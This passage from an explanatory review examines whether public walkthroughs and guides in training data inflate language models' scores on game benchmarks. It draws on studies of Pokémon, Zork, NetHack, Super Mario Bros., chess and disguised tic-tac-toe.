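The questions could also have favoured the official games. The researchers wrote the questions for Red, Crystal and Prism from walkthroughs, but those for Brown from their own playthrough and notes. The Brown questions might be harder because they don't follow the wording of a published guide. But the Prism questions also came from walkthroughs, and the models still answered only 15% to 29% of them correctly. A model can also answer some questions from knowledge of the series as a whole. For example, the move for crossing water is Surf in both Red and Crystal.

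These problems are too small to explain gaps this large. The quiz is strong evidence that the models know how to get through Red and Crystal but mostly not Brown and Prism. It doesn't measure how many points that knowledge adds, so the researchers also had an agent play the games.

### The same agent in Red and Brown

In Pokémon Red, the agent followed its opening plan. Within 100 cycles of planning and acting, it left the house, triggered the professor's scene, chose its first Pokémon, beat its rival and walked to the next town, Viridian City. There it collected a parcel for the professor, which it carried back to the laboratory. It got stuck there because its long-term memory failed, and it kept trying to choose a first Pokémon although it already had one.

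In Pokémon Brown, the same agent left the first house, visited other houses and talked to the people inside. To get a first Pokémon, the player has to walk south to the neighbouring town, where the professor appears. The agent didn't try to leave the starting town in its first 100 steps, then fell into a loop and never got a Pokémon. Similarly, the agent soon got its first Pokémon in Crystal but never got one in Prism.

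The size of this difference in score depends on which milestones are counted. Ashok and colleagues use ten for the fan-made games: the first Pokémon, the eight badges and the Elite Four. On that list, the run in Red would score one out of ten and the run in Brown would score zero. A more detailed list, with points for beating the rival, reaching Viridian City and collecting the parcel, would show a much wider gap for the same play.

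Ashok and colleagues attribute the difference to contamination. The agent's first subgoal in Red supports this explanation, because it included a fact about the game that the agent had not yet had a chance to discover. But the model that played, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was not one of the four in the quiz. The most closely related model in the quiz, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 92% on Red and 13% on Brown, so Gemini 3.6 Flash probably has a similar gap in knowledge, though nobody measured it.

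The researchers also describe only one run of each game and don't report averages over repeated runs. A language model's play varies between runs, so an agent that gets stuck in a loop in one attempt might walk out of town in the next.

Another problem is that the games begin differently. In Red, the professor's scene starts as soon as the player tries to leave town, while in Brown the player has to reach the next town. An agent that wandered at random would probably get its first Pokémon sooner in Red. The contrast between Crystal and Prism makes a coincidence less likely, but Prism has its own early tasks, such as collecting firewood to light a fireplace.

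The harness also matters. It keeps a map of places the agent has visited and is supposed to point out those with unexplored exits. Ashok and colleagues explain that in Red the agent could name its destination from memory, while in Brown it depended on the map to notice a way out of town. So the agent was poor at exploring, and its knowledge of Red hid that weakness. This fits the idea that recall replaces exploration. An agent that explored better might show a much smaller gap between the two games, even with the same knowledge of Red.

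The researchers could help separate these explanations by running the agent in Brown many times, both with and without a note that the professor is in the town to the south. If the agent usually got its first Pokémon with the note and usually didn't without it, the missing fact would be the obstacle. If it got stuck either way, the cause would be something else, perhaps trouble with basic control of the game, since models of this kind complete fewer than half of the short tasks in the same benchmark. The existing comparison illustrates well how knowledge can help, but it can't be used to measure how many points the knowledge adds.

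### Don't people bring knowledge to games too?

One objection to discounting a model's prior knowledge is that people also rely on theirs. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They designed a small platform game in which the player takes a key to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They then changed the game's appearance in several ways, keeping the layout and shortest solution the same, and had a different group of 120 people play each version. Players were not told the goal.

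| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Objects with misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among identical-looking decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder in a different colour | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
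| All this visual information hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people did. When everything was hidden, many people gave up, and the researchers had to raise the payment to keep them playing. The figure of 20 minutes may be too low, since those who quit would probably have taken longer.

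To check whether the changed versions were simply harder to see, the researchers tested a program that learns by trial and reward and starts without any knowledge of the world. On a smaller version of the game, the program did about as well with most kinds of information hidden as it did without the changes. However, it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Most of the human players' difficulty therefore came from being unable to use what they already knew.

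Human scores depend on prior knowledge, and a test that tried to remove all of it would be nearly unplayable for people. But the people in this experiment had never seen the game. They expected things that stand out to be worth visiting, things that look alike to behave alike, and keys to open doors. Dubey and colleagues found that the broadest of these expectations, about distinct objects and visual similarity, mattered more than knowing what a particular object was. Such general expectations help in thousands of games, including ones that nobody has written about yet.

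Players' assumptions can also mislead them. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed that reaching her was the goal and ended the game without finding the rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

A game-specific solution, unlike a general expectation, helps in only one place. In Pokémon, thirsty guards stand at the gates of Saffron City. The idea that a thirsty guard might accept a drink is a general expectation, while the location of the drink, a vending machine on the roof of a store in Celadon City, is a game-specific solution. If a developer removed every page about Pokémon from the training corpus, the model would still learn that thirsty people want drinks, but it would have to find the vending machine on its own. Points that come from general expectations therefore don't count as inflation, even though the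 model learned those expectations from text too.

People should also be new to a game if it is meant to test how they explore. Tsividis and colleagues recruited players who were new to the game they tested, and *ARC-AGI-3* compares models with first-time players. Someone who had finished Pokémon Red several times would be as poor a subject for a test of exploration as a model that had memorised the walkthrough.

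Knowledge of a series falls between the two. A model that has read about Red can expect a professor to hand out the first Pokémon in Brown too, even if it has read nothing about Brown. That help doesn't count as inflation under the strict definition, because the text was about another game. But a person who had never played a Pokémon game wouldn't have that help, so testers who compare a model with complete newcomers give the model a head start even if they choose an obscure game in a famous series.

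## When does knowing about a game fail to help?

A walkthrough in the training data raises a model's score only if the model retains it, recalls the relevant part at the right moment and can carry out the step. Any of these can fail, even for a famous game. Many of the studies that show this tested models from 2023 to 2025, so they are better evidence of how recall fails than of how often it fails in current models.

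### Exposure without a usable memory

Players have been publishing solutions to Zork I for decades. In the game, the player types commands to explore an underground empire, and can earn up to 350 points by solving puzzles and bringing treasures back to a trophy case. Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* that ChatGPT at the time could describe the game in general terms, but invented scenes when asked for a walkthrough, such as finding a brass lantern in the mailbox.

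During the game, a person gave ChatGPT each description and a list of legal actions. It scored 10 points, or 15 when the person also reminded it of its previous actions. It reached 35 and 40 points only when the person gave it stronger hints after it refused to choose an action. ChatGPT seems to have remembered little of the solution, so its low score doesn't show whether remembering it would have helped.

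Tsai and colleagues also fed ChatGPT the first 70 steps of a correct walkthrough and asked where particular moves would lead.

| Question | Moves as in the walkthrough | The same paths in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Where does one move lead? | 75.0% correct | 29.1% correct |
| Where do two moves lead? | 50.0% correct | 10.0% correct |

ChatGPT had learned something closer to a list of steps than a map. A list is enough while the model stays on the written route, but after one wrong turn the model has to find its own way back.

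### Knowing the advice and ignoring it

NetHack is a dungeon game with an extensive fan wiki. It builds a new dungeon every time, so guides can't give the route, but they can warn about dangers. In *BALROG*, a benchmark of six game environments, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) checked whether models follow such warnings. They asked seven models five questions, such as what happens if the player eats rotten food (possibly instant death) or climbs the stairs on the first level (the game ends). They also checked whether the same models made these mistakes in play.

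The table counts only models that encountered the situation in play. A model "knew" if it at least partly recognised that players should avoid the mistake.

| Mistake | Models that knew | Of these, made it anyway | Models that didn't know | Of these, made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | 7 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Eating too much | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Leaving the dungeon from level 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
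| Making a monster invisible | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Praying to an angry god | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| All cases | 17 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

Paglieri and colleagues call this failure to act on knowledge a "knowing-doing gap". Models made the mistake in 9 of the 17 cases where they knew better, and in 6 of the 7 cases where they didn't, so knowledge may still have helped a little. But the sample is small, and models that know more about NetHack may also be better at playing it for other reasons.

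The gap probably exists partly because quiz questions mention the danger, while during play the model has to notice it unprompted. When its character is hungry and food is available, nothing prompts the model to consider whether the food has rotted. The harness also required the next action immediately and kept only the last 16 observations, which left the model little room to reason or look back. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because models also died from overeating when the prompt advised against it.

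All the models did very badly at NetHack. BALROG measures progress by how often human players went on to win after getting as far as the model did. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%. Since a model that knew nothing about NetHack couldn't score below zero, knowledge can't have added more than 1.57 percentage points. On any benchmark where scores start at zero, inflation can't be larger than the score itself, so there is little room for it when models do badly and more as they improve.

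### Zork with and without a manual

*Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested much stronger models on Zork I: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. Opus and ChatGPT each played both with and without extended thinking. A run could last up to 500 moves. The basic prompt contained little more than the game's name and an instruction to answer with commands. The detailed prompt added advice from the original manual, including how to move and fight, and the aim of putting treasures in the trophy case.

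The models averaged less than 10% of the available points. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with about 75 out of 350. No people played for comparison. Neither the manual nor extended thinking made a clear difference, but Gerrits ran each combination of model and prompt only five times, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. The paper reports 40 runs in total, although six configurations with two prompts and five runs each would make 60.

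Knowing about Zork may still help a model. The models had probably already learned most of what was in the manual, and giving them the same information again shouldn't raise their scores. The manual also doesn't explain how to solve the puzzles. The hint booklets that Phan and colleagues tested in similar games do cover particular puzzles, and they raised the strongest models' scores by more than 30 percentage points.

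A model can know something about a game and fail to use it, so the low scores don't rule out contamination, though Gerrits suggests that they point to little or none. In Zork's maze of identical passages, Claude wrote that the maze "has a specific solution" and then considered dropping objects to mark its path. Dropping objects is an old trick among text-adventure players, so Claude may have learned the general strategy without the solution. In one run, it dropped its lantern as a marker and later entered a dark area without a light.

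Other failures had little to do with knowledge of the game. For example, ChatGPT repeatedly went back to a mailbox it had already emptied. A model can't use what it remembers about a later puzzle if it never reaches that puzzle.

Having the complete rules doesn't guarantee good play either, and it helps most when the main difficulty is working them out. The research group Epoch AI gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the rulebook, a card database and the map for the card game Earthborne Rangers. The models could take notes and played up to 30 times, but they stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21, and Epoch AI saw very little evidence of learning. In the hidden-rule games that Battleday and colleagues designed, by contrast, a description of the rules was enough for Gemini 3.1 Pro to win almost every game.

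### When the difficulty is seeing and timing

Super Mario Bros. is one of the most written-about games. In *Orak*, the harness lists the positions of obstacles and enemies as text, Mario runs to the right automatically, and the model only chooses how high to jump. GPT-5 scored 31.6 on a scale where 100 means reaching the flag. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small open model, scored 31.8. All three human novices reached the flag. GPT-5 almost certainly knows far more about Mario than Llama does, but that knowledge apparently didn't help it choose the right jump consistently.

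Ashok and colleagues tested models on 500 short tasks from ten Game Boy games, such as "Speak to Bill" in Pokémon Red. The models saw the screen and had up to 75 steps, pressing one button at a time. Famous games were not consistently easier. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, completed 38.8% of the tasks in Pokémon Red but 66% in Sword of Hope 2, a much less famous role-playing game. Success rates reached 84% in Bomberman Pocket, but no model exceeded 22% in Deja Vu, a detective game controlled with a cursor.

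This doesn't show that fame is irrelevant, because the researchers didn't match the tasks for difficulty. Most Sword of Hope tasks involve choosing from menus, while in Pokémon the player often has to walk up to a character and face them from the right tile. The task descriptions also supplied much of what a guide would add. A model told to "Speak to Bill" doesn't need to remember that doing so advances the story.

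The best model overall, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% of the tasks. Ashok and colleagues used another AI system to classify its failures and checked some of the classifications by hand. Gemini often misjudged positions on the screen or failed to interact at the right time. Some failures came from not knowing a game's rules, and better knowledge might have helped with those.

A more direct way to test whether knowledge helps is to give a model the solution and see how much further it gets. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of 34 browser adventure games, tried this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two games. In a Sherlock Holmes mystery, the researchers added hints from a walkthrough whenever the model went 100 steps without reaching a milestone. The model finished the game in 758 steps with the hints, but had reached only one milestone after 1,000 steps without them.

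In the second game, Computer Office Escape, the model got hints every 50 steps and still didn't reach the first milestone. This is probably largely because the hints are harder to act on than those in the Sherlock Holmes game. One Sherlock Holmes hint is to give a newspaper to a bird, which leaves little to work out. The first hint in the office game is to look at the pattern of some books and click the matching pattern on a computer, so a model that has memorised the hint still has to see the pattern correctly.

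### Why comparing models can hide the effect

*FlashAdventure* also compared what two models knew with how well they played. The researchers asked ten questions about five of the games. GPT-4o gave partly correct answers to three, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to none. Yet with the same harness, Claude reached 6.6% of the milestones and GPT-4o 4.6%.

*FlashAdventure* presents this as another knowing-doing gap, but only one of the three answers clearly fits. GPT-4o recognised that the player could enter a tent and find something inside, but didn't do so in play. On another question, it knew that the player could get a newspaper and was wrong about how, but did the right thing in the game. Of the seven quiz situations that came up in play, GPT-4o handled five correctly and Claude four.

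A more basic problem is that the comparison can't rule out inflation, which depends on how the same model would have scored without the overlap, not on how another model scored. GPT-4o might have done even worse without the little it remembered, and Claude might have played better for reasons unrelated to these games.

Orak's results for Pokémon Red need the same caution. Each score is the percentage of 12 story events that the model triggered on the way to beating the first gym leader. All the models used the same harness, which gave them the game state as text.

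| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7 |
| o3-mini | 0 |
| Human novices | 86.1 |

The developers of all these models could collect the same public guides to Pokémon Red, so the availability of guides doesn't guarantee a good score. OpenAI's o3-mini is the most striking example because it did well in other games, with the highest score of any model in both Ace Attorney and 2048.

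But nobody measured how much each model remembered about Pokémon. Ashok and colleagues quizzed models that could have learned from the same guides and found that they knew very different amounts about Red. Some of the spread in Orak's scores may come from such differences. The table doesn't show how much of GPT-5's 88.9, if any, is inflation.

### When recall makes play worse

Knowledge of a game can also lower a model's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, searched Pokémon Blue for the Tea, an item that exists only in the remakes. That memory hurt its performance, even if other things it remembered about Pokémon helped.

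Such errors are most likely when a game has several versions with the same places and characters, because guides to the different versions read much alike. Updates that change a game's rules could cause the same problem. But testers can't rely on these errors to cancel out score inflation, since most of a guide may still apply.

Even advice based on the right game can make play worse. Ashok and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B write guides based on exploration of the first game in each series, then consult them during the short tasks. Its success rate rose from 72% to 88% in Bomberman Pocket but fell by more than a quarter in the first Deja Vu game. The average hardly changed, from 40.7% to 41.5%. Some of the advice may have been wrong, so these results don't show how accurate public guides would affect play. But a model that remembers a forum tip also has to judge whether the tip applies.

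### Which scores can recall raise most?

Recall should raise a score most when the remembered text names an exact action, the game is the same every time, and the model can already carry out that action. The last column of the table is an inference from the studies above, since nobody has measured inflation across all these cases.

| Game and score | What public text can supply | What can still stop the model | Room for inflation |
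|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones in a text adventure | The commands, in order | Losing its place or repeating itself | Large |
| Badges in Pokémon, with a harness that reads the map | Where to go and which items to use | Losing battles or forgetting earlier progress | Large |
| Badges in Pokémon, from the screen alone | Where to go and which items to use | Misreading the screen or mistiming a button | Small for models that control the game badly |
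| Progress in NetHack | Warnings and general strategy | Not noticing when the advice applies | Moderate for a model that plays well |
| Distance in Super Mario Bros. | Level layouts and general tips | Misjudging a jump | Small |
| Short tasks with a stated goal | Controls and a few special rules | Misreading the screen or mistiming a button | Small |

The two Pokémon rows differ only in the harness. Ashok and colleagues point out that the harness in Gemini Plays Pokémon, a playthrough by Google's Gemini model, read the game's memory directly to find which tiles the player could walk on. This makes the model's task easier for reasons unrelated to overlap. But more of the remaining difficulty is then in knowing where to go, which a guide explains. A better harness can therefore increase inflation even if the model and its training data stay the same.

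Poor vision and a tendency to repeat failed actions limit what a model can gain from a remembered walkthrough, but developers are trying to fix both. If they succeed, a new model could benefit more from the same training text than its predecessor did. NetHack's random dungeons offer more lasting protection against inflated scores. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so even a model with perfect vision and memory can't recall a route through it.

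## What happens when a familiar game is made unfamiliar?

NetHack builds a new dungeon for every player, but most famous games are the same each time. Testers can change such a game and see whether a model plays the changed version as well as the original. The model's score should drop much more if it recalls its moves than if it works them out. However, a change that makes a game unfamiliar often makes it harder too, which makes the results harder to interpret.

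| What the tester changes | Example | What the model can still reuse | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position | Chess pieces on random squares | The rules and general strategy | The position may be harder for anyone |
| The rules or starting setup | Chess with knights and bishops swapped | Whatever still applies | The model has to remember the exception |
| The names and story | Tic-tac-toe retold as a number game | Everything, if it recognises the game | The model has to translate |

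An unfamiliar position keeps the same rules but gives the model no remembered move to rely on, so it tests whether the model can apply the rules without a precedent. Changing the rules makes some remembered moves wrong, which tests whether the model can set aside what it learned. Disguising a game changes its names, story or notation but keeps its structure, so the correct moves are the same and the model loses only the cues for recalling them.

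### Chess positions that nobody has discussed

Chess is well suited to tests with unfamiliar positions, because most games soon leave the familiar openings and reach positions that nobody has recorded. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker used this in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They assembled three sets of 500 positions:

- *Common positions* occur at least 1,000 times in a database of 2.7 million games by strong players. They all come from the first few moves of a game.
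- *Random-play positions* result from ten random legal moves by each side. None is in the database, but the board still resembles an ordinary game.
- *Artificial positions* have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Many could never arise in a real game, though the rules still determine which moves are legal.

Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name the best move. The researchers scored the answers by centipawn loss. A centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn, and the loss is how much worse the player's position becomes because of the move, according to the chess engine Stockfish:

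loss = evaluation before the move − evaluation after it

If a player is ahead by 50 centipawns and a move leaves them behind by 30, the loss is 80. Negative losses count as zero, and the maximum is 1,000, which is also the penalty for an illegal move. A move that loses less than 10 is about as good as the engine's own choice, while one that loses well over 100 is a blunder.

The table shows the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets.

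| Model and setting | Common | Random-play | Artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning | 14.0 (0.2%) | 207.2 (8.2%) | 728.6 (51.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest reasoning | 34.8 (2.2%) | 434.1 (17.0%) | 829.7 (72.0%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 55.5 (3.0%) | 440.8 (21.0%) | 838.0 (65.0%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9.3 (0%) | 69.5 (0%) | 286.8 (12.4%) |

The GPT-5 rows come from a second analysis, which took each move from a different notation in the same answer and used a shallower engine search. In the main analysis, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost 11.7 centipawns in common positions and 298.8 in artificial ones.

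One common position was the Ruy López, an opening that players have studied for centuries. GPT-4o and GPT-5 with moderate reasoning both chose the standard reply, which moves a pawn to attack White's bishop. In one artificial position, White was in check. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave illegal moves that left White in check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning got out of check, but with a capture that gave up a winning position.

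The choice of positions also affects how much progress a benchmark appears to show. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, average loss fell by 71% in common positions but by only 9% in artificial ones. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, it fell by 70% in common positions and 6% in artificial ones. Moderate reasoning, however, cut GPT-5's loss in artificial positions by about two thirds.

### Are the artificial positions simply harder?

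The models did worse in unfamiliar positions, but those positions might be harder for any player. For comparison, Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), a neural-network engine that learned only by playing against itself. With two seconds per position, its average loss ranged from 3.91 to 53.73 centipawns across the three sets. The lower figure is probably for common positions and the higher for artificial ones. If so, Lc0 lost about 14 times as much in the artificial positions. Lc0 had no human advice to recall in any position, so something else made the artificial ones harder for it.

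To make this ratio comparable with the language models', the next table covers only legal moves. Each illegal move is scored as a loss of 1,000, and these moves make up much of the language models' loss, but Lc0 made none. The figures for Gemini and Claude are calculated from their average losses and illegal-move rates.

| Player | Loss in common positions | Loss in artificial positions | Ratio |
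|---|---|---|---|
| Lc0 | 3.9 | 53.7 | 14 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9.3 | 185.8 | 20 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 26.3 | 537.2 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 392 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 439 | 37 |

The models' ratios are larger than Lc0's, but by much less than the raw scores suggest. Lc0 has no human games to remember, and its score also rises steeply, so a model's rise from 12 to 439 does not by itself show that its play has collapsed. Bad moves can do more damage on a board where many pieces are undefended.

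Lc0 is also an imperfect gauge of difficulty, because the artificial boards may have been unfamiliar to it too. Its practice games would rarely, if ever, have produced boards like them. Ratios also make players who are bad everywhere look better than they are. GPT-3.5 had a ratio of only 1.5 when illegal moves counted, because it lost 648 centipawns in common positions and couldn't lose more than 1,000.

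Pleiss and colleagues tried another correction, dividing each model's loss on legal moves by the loss of a player choosing legal moves at random. In common positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about a quarter as much as the random player. In artificial positions, none of the GPT models did better than random without more reasoning. This makes it less likely that more damaging mistakes explain the whole decline, but good moves may still be harder to find in artificial positions. The researchers accept that they can't fully separate novelty from difficulty, and they have no results from people on the same positions.

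### Why illegal moves are stronger evidence

Anyone may struggle to find a strong move in an unfamiliar position, but the rules are the same in every position. A player who knows them should need more time to check that a move is legal, but shouldn't make many more mistakes. Pleiss and colleagues therefore put more weight on the rise in illegal moves than on centipawn loss. Lc0 made no illegal moves, but this adds little to the argument because chess engines choose from a list of legal moves that their software generates.

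However, legal moves are also harder to find in some positions than in others. A player in check must get out of it, which rules out most moves. The side to move was in check in 54% of the artificial positions but in only 0.4% of the common ones. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the artificial set were made in check. A model that tends to overlook checks would do badly on the artificial positions even if it had learned nothing from recorded games.

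Claude's 72% illegal-move rate may also be too high because many of its answers were cut off. The researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers on artificial positions reached the limit because Claude reasoned at length instead of giving the short answer they asked for. They counted a cut-off answer as illegal if it contained no legal move. Without the cut-off answers, the rate was 54.3%, though the remaining positions may have been easier.

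The random-play positions are a better test because they largely avoid both problems. Only 17 of the 500 had a check, and only one of Claude's answers reached the limit. Gemini made 41 illegal moves in this set and Claude made 85. Even if all 17 positions with a check led to illegal moves, Gemini made at least 24 in the other positions and Claude made at least 68. In all 500 common positions, Gemini made 1 illegal move and Claude made 11.

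This is the study's best evidence that the models relied on familiar positions even to follow the rules, but it doesn't completely rule out difficulty as an explanation. After ten random moves by each side, the pieces are scattered, so a model has to reconstruct a messier board from the line of text than it would in an opening, where most pieces are still on their starting squares. The text itself may also be easier to process if the model has often seen the same string of characters.

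More reasoning removed much of the problem. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made no illegal moves in the random-play positions. In the artificial positions, it made illegal moves in 21.9% of those with a check but only 0.9% of the rest. With more reasoning, GPT-5 could evidently apply the rules in unfamiliar positions, though it still had trouble with checks.

Pleiss and colleagues found that each additional reasoning token reduced the loss by a smaller percentage in unfamiliar positions, and they suggest that reasoning therefore mainly amplifies what a model has memorised. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per common position and 17,000 per artificial one, so the extra tokens did bring diminishing returns. But reasoning reduced the loss by the largest percentage (85%, against 77% in common positions) in the random-play positions, none of which were in the database. That fits better with the view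 that reasoning can partly replace recall.

### Models trained only on chess

A model can play on unfamiliar boards without making so many illegal moves. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a small model on about 525 million positions from online games, each paired with the engine's best move. They removed every position that can arise only after a pawn has turned into another piece, such as a board with three white queens. They tested the model on such boards and on others it could not have seen.

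One test used starting positions from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements, the same for both players. Bobby Fischer proposed the variant in 1996 to remove the advantage of memorised openings, according to *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025).

| Positions | Legal moves | Engine's first choice | Among engine's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
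| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Chess960 starts | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Large groups of white knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The model still made mostly legal moves on unfamiliar boards, so it hadn't just stored a list of moves for known positions. Its choice of move suffered much more than its ability to play legally. The drop in Chess960 is partly an artefact, since many first moves are about equally good and the model usually picked one of the engine's top ten. That explanation doesn't apply to the boards full of knights and rooks.

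These results aren't directly comparable with those of Gemini and Claude, because Mészáros and colleagues trained their model only on chess. Also, on the boards with many knights and rooks, Black has only a king, so White can never be in check, which removes the main source of illegal moves in the artificial positions. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn the rules from ordinary games and apply them to very different positions, while its ability to choose good moves depends more on the training data.

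*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) tests whether high scores on chess puzzles show an understanding of chess. Tang trained several versions of KinGPT, a tiny model that only outputs a move for a given position, and tested them all on 300 puzzles (600 positions) in which the player has to force checkmate within three moves.

| Model | Training on chess | Correct moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
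| KinGPT-Woodpecker | 13.3 million puzzle positions | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT-Beaver | 54,681 positions from engine games | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| KinGPT-Chimera | Both of these sets | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT-Base | Games, puzzles and chess websites | 27.9% | 83.7% |

ChessGPT-Base has about 120 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) as KinGPT, but the two versions of KinGPT trained on puzzles did far better. Tang concludes that pattern-matching explains much of the success of chess-trained language models. The patterns must be fairly general, because Tang removed the test positions from KinGPT's training set. But a good puzzle score doesn't require any of the broader abilities people might infer from it.

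KinGPT-Beaver may have scored very low because it never learned chess. It trained on about 240 times fewer positions than Woodpecker, for a twentieth as long, and often couldn't produce a legal move. Its score therefore isn't enough to conclude that skill learned from games doesn't carry over to puzzles. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of positions from games and puzzles.

Tang also found that scores depend on details that shouldn't matter much. ChessGPT's developers had reported that telling the model how soon it could force checkmate raised its accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%. On Tang's puzzles, the same kind of hint raised it only from 27.9% to 30.5%. For RedPajama, the general model from which ChessGPT was made, the hint cut the share of legal moves from 19.3% to 3.1%, which suggests that RedPajama didn't have a firm grasp of the rules.

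These experiments concern the kinds of positions in a model's training data, and KinGPT was not trained on forums or opening guides. The experiments matter for public games because puzzle collections are public too. A model trained on millions of these puzzles could score highly on a benchmark of similar ones, even if every test position was new.

### Changing the rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues ran the best-known early test with changed rules in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They took 11 tasks that language models did well, from arithmetic to chess, and changed an assumption in each. In arithmetic, the models had to add in base 9 instead of base 10.

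In the chess task, the models had to decide whether the first four moves of a game were legal. In the altered version, knights and bishops swapped starting squares, which makes many familiar moves illegal. For example, players often move White's kingside knight to f3 early in the game, but it now starts on f1 and can't reach f3 in one move. The pieces still move as usual, so this changes the setup rather than the rules. The altered version of the card game SET did change a rule. Players normally look for three cards on which each feature is either all the same or all different, but now exactly two of the cards had to have the same number of shapes.

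A model might fail an altered task because it ignored the new instructions, so Wu and colleagues added easier questions to check that it had understood them, such as where the knights and bishops now stood. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, yet it did consistently worse on the altered tasks than on the normal ones. GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM 2 showed the same general pattern. However, the models still did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, and models that were better at the normal version tended to be better at the altered one. The researchers conclude that a model can both recite and reason.

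The lower scores may also overstate the role of recall. A model could imagine the normal chessboard first and then swap the pieces. Wu and colleagues point out that this extra step would make the altered task harder even for a model that reasons well, although taking it would itself suggest reliance on the familiar version. They tried to choose alterations of equal difficulty, but they doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists.

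These were models from 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length. Later tests give mixed evidence on whether reasoning helps:

- *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes games with hidden exceptions to the normal rules, which a model had to infer. On one such chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25%.
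- In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models looked at pictures of altered chess starting positions and counted the pieces. Here, all three reasoning models scored above 26%, while the two others stayed below 10%.
- *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a test outside games in which the premises contradicted what the model had learned. A small model trained by reinforcement learning fell from 74.8% to 41.2%.

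These tests differ from the swapped-pieces test because the model has to infer an unknown rule or count pieces in a picture, rather than apply a rule that the tester has stated. Still, the contrast suggests that longer reasoning can help a model notice a change but can also lead it to a wrong assumption.

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave models the complete rules of various games in a formal language and asked what would happen after certain moves. The rules of one game, *farmers*, apparently had something missing, so that a player who buys or grows one kind of item loses any other kinds they hold. Gemini 2.5 Pro could spot the omission when asked directly. But when the models predicted the next state, they let players keep their goods, as common sense would suggest, and so got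 the answer wrong. Their general knowledge overrode the rules in the prompt, even though nobody had planned a trick.

Testers can also keep the rules and reverse the question. *RetroChessBench* (2026) asks models to reconstruct how a chess position must have come about, rather than choose the next move. In five of its tasks, all four attempts failed. The tasks were chosen using earlier failures, so this result doesn't show how often models fail at such problems in general.

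### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

Disguising a game, unlike setting up a strange position or adding a new rule, does not change how hard the correct moves are to find in principle. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) tested nine models on disguised tic-tac-toe. The simplest disguise replaced X and O with B and W and left out the game's name.

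In another version, the players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit into a three-by-three grid with the rows 2-7-6, 9-5-1 and 4-3-8, in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. Claiming 5 is the same as taking the centre square. A harder version adds 5 to every number, so the winning sum becomes 30. Another turns the original number game into a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

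Each model played 100 games of every version against a perfect opponent. The table shows how many of each model's moves were optimal, excluding positions where every move was equally good. The figure in brackets is the share of the model's reasoning summaries that named tic-tac-toe.

| Model | Original | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 88.8% (93%) | 78.5% (42%) | 84.4% (48%) |
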